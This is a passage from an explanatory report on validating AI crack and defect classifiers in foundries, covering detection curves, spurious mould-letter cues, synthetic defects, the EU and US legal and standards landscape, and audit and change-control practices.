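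Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, fitted such a curve to a neural network's results on 239 photographs. They compared it with two published curves for human inspectors, one from a study by Campbell and colleagues and one from an industry guideline by DNV GL. The formulas give these probabilities:

| Crack length | Neural network | Inspectors, Campbell study | Inspectors, DNV GL guideline |
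|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| 37 mm | 77% | 55% | 50% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| 300 mm | 95% | 99% | 88% |

The Campbell study had no cracks longer than about 137 mm, so its last figure is an extrapolation. The network's results also depend on a very low threshold, at which it raised false alarms in 20% of images. Kompanets and colleagues accept the false alarms because people can check them.

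Size is not the only thing that matters to a learned model. When the researchers added image resolution to the formula, the fit improved significantly. For a crack 100 mm long, the predicted probability of detection rose from 47% at 0.5 pixels per millimetre to 97% at 17. The foundry could add the mould in the same way:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ log a + β₂s,

where s is 1 for mould B and 0 for mould A. If β₂ is clearly above zero, the classifier is better at catching flaws of the same size from mould B. Without this term, the curve can be misleading. Suppose the classifier finds 95% of 1 mm pinholes from mould B and 60% of those from mould A. If nine tenths of the test flaws come from mould B, the combined figure is 91.5%, which looks good enough for a 90% target. *Quantifying the effect of X-ray scattering for data generation* (2023) similarly points out that an ordinary curve averages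 over different objects and over the position and shape of their defects.

The shape of the curve can also reveal a spurious cue. As flaws shrink, the detection rate should fall towards the false reject rate for flawless parts. If a classifier rejects defective castings from mould B because of their letters, it will do so even when their pinholes are too small to see, so its curve for that mould will be high and nearly flat.

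The bridge photographs contain possible spurious cues. Kompanets and colleagues chose the 239 images because inspectors had marked each crack's length on the steel, and in some of the dataset's images inspectors had also scraped off paint at the crack's tips. The network could have learned to look for these signs, and the researchers did not test it on the same cracks without them. The sample also includes only cracks that inspectors had already found, so it may underrepresent those that are hardest to find.

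A curve for a learned model applies to one set of weights, one threshold and one way of preparing images, so the foundry has to measure it again after retraining. Kompanets and colleagues cite a minimum of 60 samples per curve. They added shrunken copies of their photographs to reach that minimum for each of four resolution ranges. The copies show the effect of lower resolution but add no new cracks.

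### Synthetic and seeded defects

Since real defects are scarce, a foundry may want to make some. It can seed a flaw in a sound casting, for example by drilling a small hole, or add a synthetic one to the photograph. It then knows the flaw's exact size and position, and can put matching flaws on castings from both moulds. Engineers already use computer simulations in non-destructive testing. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis of functional risk curves based on Gaussian processes* (2017) describes how they combine these with experiments to build detection curves, an approach called model-assisted probability of detection.

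Artificial flaws can introduce their own spurious cues. A drilled hole may be rounder than a gas pore and have bright tool marks at its rim. A pasted pinhole may be sharper than the metal around it or have a faint border. If the model has trained on flaws made the same way, it may score well by detecting these traces, even if it cannot find a natural pore. Artificial flaws can also be too easy to detect, like the loose nails on the Stellantis valve bodies.

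The foundry can check for editing traces by using the same software to paste patches of sound metal into images of good castings. If the classifier rejects 2% of the unedited images but 30% of the patched ones, it is responding to the editing. For drilled holes, the foundry can do a partial check by making similar tool marks on good castings without leaving a hole. Artificial pinholes are too easy to detect if the classifier finds 95% of them but only 70% of natural pinholes of the same size.

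Seeded and synthetic flaws are most useful as an inexpensive way to find failures. If the classifier catches a pasted pinhole on a casting from mould B but misses the same one on a casting from mould A, the foundry has found a possible mould-related failure before collecting many real defects. But a perfect score on 2,995 pasted pinholes would put an upper limit on the miss rate for pasted pinholes only, not for real ones.

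## What do standards, law and industry practice require before deployment?

None of the main laws and standards that apply in December 2026 specifically requires a foundry to check whether its classifier uses mould letters to predict defects. European and US law mostly regulates the casting, the car it goes into or the machine around the camera, and leaves the inspection method to the manufacturer. Industry standards do call for tests of inspection systems, but a biased model can pass them if the test parts have the same link between mould and defect as the training images.

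### Is an inspection model high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties, such as risk management and checks on training data, for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, under listed EU laws on goods such as machinery, lifts and vehicles, if the product needs a conformity assessment by a third party.

An inspection model's legal status depends on where it is used as well as on what it detects. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a safety component is part of the regulated product or intended to be. A classifier that inspects brake castings stays in the foundry, so it is not part of the car. But detecting worn safety-related parts counts as a safety function under the guidelines, so the same network could be a safety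 component if a lift manufacturer built it into its lifts to look for cracks in their parts.

The foundry's classifier may be part of an inspection station, which can be a regulated machine. The guidelines treat false negatives as malfunctions, so a lawyer could argue that a classifier that misses cracked brake parts endangers people. However, the danger must arise in the context of the regulated product, and a missed crack endangers the car's driver, not the people near the station. The argument would also fail unless the station needed third-party assessment. The European Parliament notes that this is compulsory for six categories of machinery, including safety components that use machine learning for safety functions. A station that only sorts castings does not appear to fit any of them.

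A classifier for brake castings is therefore probably not high-risk, and one for cosmetic scratches almost certainly isn't. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarified that systems intended solely for quality control of "non-safety related aspects" have no safety function. The status of the brake-casting classifier is less certain. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

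The July amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products and their safety components. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that these dates are fixed, even if technical standards are late, and that systems already in use are covered only after a significant design change. Because the list of sensitive uses includes workforce management, a factory that used AI to score its inspectors, for instance on how many planted defects they found, might have a high-risk system even if its casting classifier was not one.

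If the classifier counted as high-risk, the AI Act's rules on training data would come closest to requiring a search for the mould cue, because they cover biases likely to affect health and safety. Otherwise, a foundry's main duty is to support its staff's understanding of AI. That duty already applies to ordinary AI systems but does not require any particular level of knowledge.

### The machine around the model

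The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. It protects people from hazards such as moving parts. An inspection station with a motor or conveyor normally counts as a machine, while a camera on a fixed stand does not. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a factory that builds a machine for its own use has the duties of a manufacturer.

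One station could contain two networks, one that judges castings and one that stops a robot when a person comes too close. Only the second has a safety function under the regulation. Manufacturers must keep the installed versions of safety software traceable for five years after each upload. If the software is "self-evolving", the machine must also be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that "self-evolving" includes trained models that no longer learn in use, but that is one company's interpretation.

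The July amendment took machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies directly, and requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the gap this leaves for systems that protect workers. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the general safety requirements still apply in the meantime. Neither the gap nor the future rules are likely to affect a network that only sorts castings.

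Retraining that network would not normally trigger a new assessment of the station either. A change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates or increases a hazard that requires extra protective measures. A foundry could replace its classifier with one that misses every defect from mould A without making the station more dangerous to its operators.

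### Liability for a missed defect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for injuries from defective products even if they took reasonable care. A foundry can be liable alongside the carmaker for a defective casting in a finished car, and a good inspection record is not in itself a defence.

Manufacturers may still need their inspection records in court. Once an injured person has made a plausible case, a judge can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if it fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive also treats software as a product. But if inspection software missed a crack in a car part, it is unclear whether an injured driver could claim against the software's supplier, since the software was never part of the car. A cosmetic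 scratch would rarely lead to a claim, because the directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself.

The United States has no general federal law comparable to the AI Act. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the road-safety regulator does not approve inspection systems in advance. Carmakers must report a safety defect to the regulator within five working days of identifying it, as Hyundai did for its steering knuckles. Product liability is mainly governed by state law, and manufacturers are generally liable for a part that departs from its intended design, even if they inspected it carefully.

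US aviation rules are more specific. For critical castings in large aeroplanes, manufacturers must inspect the whole surface visually and with liquid penetrant (a dye that seeps into cracks), or an equivalent method. They must also inspect important internal areas with X-rays or an equivalent. A camera-based classifier could not replace the dye test without evidence that it was equivalent, and it could not replace the X-rays. The rules do not specifically require separate results for each mould.

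### What would the technical standards have caught?

Car-industry suppliers usually have to follow IATF 16949, a quality-management standard, as a condition of their contracts. It requires them to study how reliable their inspection systems are, a process called measurement-system analysis. The usual manual, from the US-based Automotive Industry Action Group, gives an example for pass-or-fail inspection in which three people each judge 50 parts three times. The study compares their verdicts with one another and with the correct answer. A common measure of agreement is kappa:

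κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and pₑ is the share expected by chance.

A classifier that reads only the mould letter would be very consistent, since a casting's letter is the same at every inspection. If the study used 20 good castings from mould A and 20 defective ones from mould B, the classifier would match every correct answer and kappa would be 1. With ten castings from each of the four combinations of mould and quality, it would match only half the correct answers, the rate expected by chance, and kappa would be 0. Whether the analysis reveals the flaw therefore depends on who chooses the parts and how.

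German engineering associations publish a more specialised guideline, VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632, for factories that buy machine-vision systems. Part 3, VDI's *Machine vision/industrial image processing* (2017), covers acceptance tests for systems that sort parts into classes. Part 3.1 contains methods for checking classification performance, according to VDI's *Machine vision/industrial image processing*, a description of that part from 2020. A buyer can test the system on a catalogue of sample parts or on current production.

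A catalogue drawn from the foundry's original collection would miss the mould cue. A test on current production would expose it quickly if both moulds were running. If only mould A was running, the buyer would have to inspect the passed castings to discover the problem. The guideline is voluntary, but a buyer and supplier can make it binding by writing it into their contract. They could also require defective parts from every mould.

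The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) advises the nuclear industry. Its Recommended Practice 13 (2021) covers non-destructive testing systems that use machine learning. ENIQ's general approach combines practical trials with a technical justification, a written argument for why the inspection should find the defects that matter. A justification that explained how the training images were collected could have revealed that good and defective castings came from different moulds. The guidance is voluntary unless a regulator or plant operator adopts it, and it is not aimed at foundries.

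ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers AI in functional safety. Functional safety concerns systems that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as the network that stops the robot. The report describes risks and possible methods but sets no binding requirements. A foundry could use these methods for the casting classifier, but the report does not require it to check for the mould cue.

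| Law or standard | Is it binding? | Would it have caught the mould cue? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with high-risk rules from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably not, because the classifier is probably not high-risk |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, from January 2027 | No, because it covers hazards from the machine |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, through national law | Only after an injury, if the evidence came out in court |
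| US vehicle and aviation rules | Yes | Not specifically |
| Measurement-system analysis | Usually by contract | Only if the test parts break the link between mould and defect |
| VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 | By contract | Only with suitable test parts, including checks of passed ones |
| ENIQ Recommended Practice 13 | Only if a regulator or operator adopts it | Possibly, through the technical justification |
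| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Not directly |

### A file to complete before launch

A foundry can fill these gaps with a file that someone other than the developer reviews before deployment. The five parts proposed here are based on the failures described earlier, but no study has tested them together.

**Where the images came from.** For every image, the file records the part, mould, batch, date, camera, lighting and labeller. The foundry counts good and defective images for each mould, batch and camera. In the casting collection, these counts would have shown that no mould supplied both good and defective images. A broader check is to train a simple model to predict the labels from these records alone. If the model does much better than guessing on new parts, the collection may contain a shortcut. This check takes a few hours at most, but it cannot detect differences that nobody recorded, such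 as a slight change of focus.

**The search for cues.** The file lists the cues the team looked for, the methods it used and what it found. A domain expert marks each cue as legitimate, spurious or unresolved, gives a reason and signs the verdict. For example, the expert might mark a mould letter as spurious because it identifies the tool and not the condition of the metal, a reason another engineer can check. An unresolved cue should lead to a further test or a limit on use. Only tests can show whether the classifier still uses a cue, because the expert's verdict covers only the cue itself.

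The file lists missed defects and false rejects separately for each mould, with the number of parts behind each figure. It also includes tests under changed conditions, with swapped letters, dimmer lamps and a slightly moved camera. The team sets the required results before seeing the scores, using the sample sizes discussed in the previous section.

The **limits of use** include the approved part numbers, moulds, cameras and software versions, the smallest flaw the system can reliably find and the types of flaw it cannot detect. Software can enforce some of these limits. For example, a separate program could read the mould letter, send castings from unapproved moulds to an inspector, and cover the letter before the image reaches the classifier so that it does not influence the classification of the metal.

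The factory must be able to fall back on manual inspection if the system fails. At ten seconds per casting, inspecting 10,000 castings takes about 28 hours, which is a day's work for five people inspecting for six hours each. Without those people, managers would have to stop the line, store the castings or keep using a system they no longer trust. The file should name the person who can make that decision and explain what happens to castings the system has already passed.

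When inspecting for appearance, a factory could accept wider uncertainty and less formal review, because a missed scratch on a cover may only lead to a complaint. For brake parts and aerospace castings, the classifier should not pass parts on its own if their mould has an empty cell in the table of moulds and defects.

### A trial beside the existing inspection

During a trial run, the classifier labels every casting, but the labels don't affect which castings pass, and inspectors work as before without seeing them. The foundry then re-examines every casting that the classifier or an inspector rejected.

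This comparison also gives a rough estimate of how many defects both missed. Suppose the inspectors find 80 defective castings, the classifier finds 90, and 72 are on both lists. The classifier therefore caught 72 of the inspectors' 80, or 90%. If the two make errors independently, the classifier's 90 are also about 90% of all the defective castings, so the total is

N ≈ (80 × 90)/72 = 100.

Together they found 98 of an estimated 100 defects, so both missed about two. The true number missed is probably higher, because faint defects are difficult for both. If there were another ten that neither could see, the estimate would still be 100.

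The trial has to include every mould the classifier will handle, and the foundry should make the estimate for each. Two weeks with only mould B would provide no evidence about mould A. A longer trial can also cover different shifts, cleaning schedules and lamp changes.

### Audits of passed parts

After launch, most factories will check rejected parts, because every false reject wastes a good part. This check shows how often rejections are wrong, but it can't find missed defects, which are among the parts that passed. The factory therefore also has to inspect a regular random sample of passed parts by an independent method.

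A small audit can detect a serious failure but cannot confirm that the system works very well. In the earlier example, a system with 95% recall passed 5 of the 100 defective castings in a batch of 10,000. A random sample of 300 passed castings has about a one-in-seven chance of including any of those five. If the system had stopped detecting defects and passed the whole batch, a sample of the same size would have a 95% chance of including a defective casting. If the auditors themselves miss 30% of defects, the chance of discovering the failure falls to 88%. X-rays or precise measurements may therefore be worth the cost for a small sample.

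Sampling each mould separately makes the audit more likely to reveal a spurious cue. Suppose a batch comes equally from moulds A and B, and the classifier misses every defect from mould A but none from mould B. A mixed sample of 300 passed castings has a 78% chance of including a missed defect, while a sample of 300 from mould A alone has a 95% chance.

Some factories may prefer to audit castings that only just passed. This helps find borderline defects, but a classifier that relies only on the mould scores good and defective castings from the same mould identically, so the audit can miss defective castings that passed easily. Part of the sample therefore has to be random.

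### When to test again, and who may change the model

A model approved for one set of conditions needs new evidence when those conditions change. Even a minor software update can affect its performance, as in the resizing experiment, where one detector missed far more defects.

| Change | What to do before relying on the system again |
|---|---|
| New or repaired mould | Test good and defective castings from it, with manual inspection until enough are available |
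| New lens, lamp or camera position | Photograph a set of reference castings again, compare the scores and reset the threshold if necessary |
| New software, including image processing | Run stored images through the old and new versions, then test the reference castings |
| New limits in the specification | Relabel the test castings from their recorded measurements and repeat the acceptance test |
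| Retraining, a new threshold or new memory-bank entries | Repeat the tests for each mould on parts that played no role in the change |

Running stored images through new software shows whether the software has changed the decisions, but cannot reveal a dirty lens. Photographing the same reference castings again tests the lamps, lens and software together. The castings can rust or pick up scratches, so the foundry also needs to check them and replace them from time to time.

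Mould maintenance calls for an extra audit even if the inspection system has not changed, as the Hyundai recall illustrates. After each maintenance job, a foundry could inspect more of the first castings using a method that can detect weaknesses inside the metal. Signs of gradual drift, such as a steady change in the average score or reject rate, should also trigger a check. A stable reject rate is only weak reassurance, because more false rejects can hide a rise in missed defects.

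The factory also needs to control who can change the model. Raising the threshold takes seconds and reduces false rejects, so it is tempting when production is behind schedule, but it can let more defects through. Marking one defective part as "normal" can also make a detector with a memory bank miss more defects. One person should propose each change and another should approve it after seeing the test results. A log should record the old and new versions, the reason and both names, and the factory should keep the old version in case it needs to restore it. The Machinery Regulation's records for safety software are a reasonable template, although they are not compulsory here.

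In an emergency, any inspector should be able to switch the line to manual inspection, but only authorised staff should be able to switch the model back on.

### Are these demands worth the cost?

Finding defective castings takes the most effort. If 1% of castings are defective, ruling out a miss rate of 5% or more for each of two moulds means inspecting about 11,800 castings, by the earlier calculation. At ten seconds each, that takes about 33 hours. A line that makes 10,000 castings a day produces that many in little more than a day, but one that makes 200 a day needs 59 days. Aerospace foundries may need years because their batches are small and defects are rare.

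Delaying a better system also does harm, because inspectors miss many defects themselves and the foundry will ship those castings in the meantime. It can avoid much of this by first using the classifier only to recheck castings that inspectors have passed. With the figures from the trial example, this would raise the number of defective castings found from 80 to 98 out of 100. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of good castings, inspectors would also have to re-examine about 200 of them in a batch of 10,000.

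This arrangement saves no labour, and saving labour may be why the foundry wanted the classifier. But a spurious cue does less harm, because the classifier can't exempt a casting from manual inspection. Inspectors may still become less careful because they expect the classifier to catch what they miss, so the foundry also needs to check their own detection rate. Once the foundry has collected enough defective examples from a mould, it can let the classifier pass castings from that mould without manual inspection.
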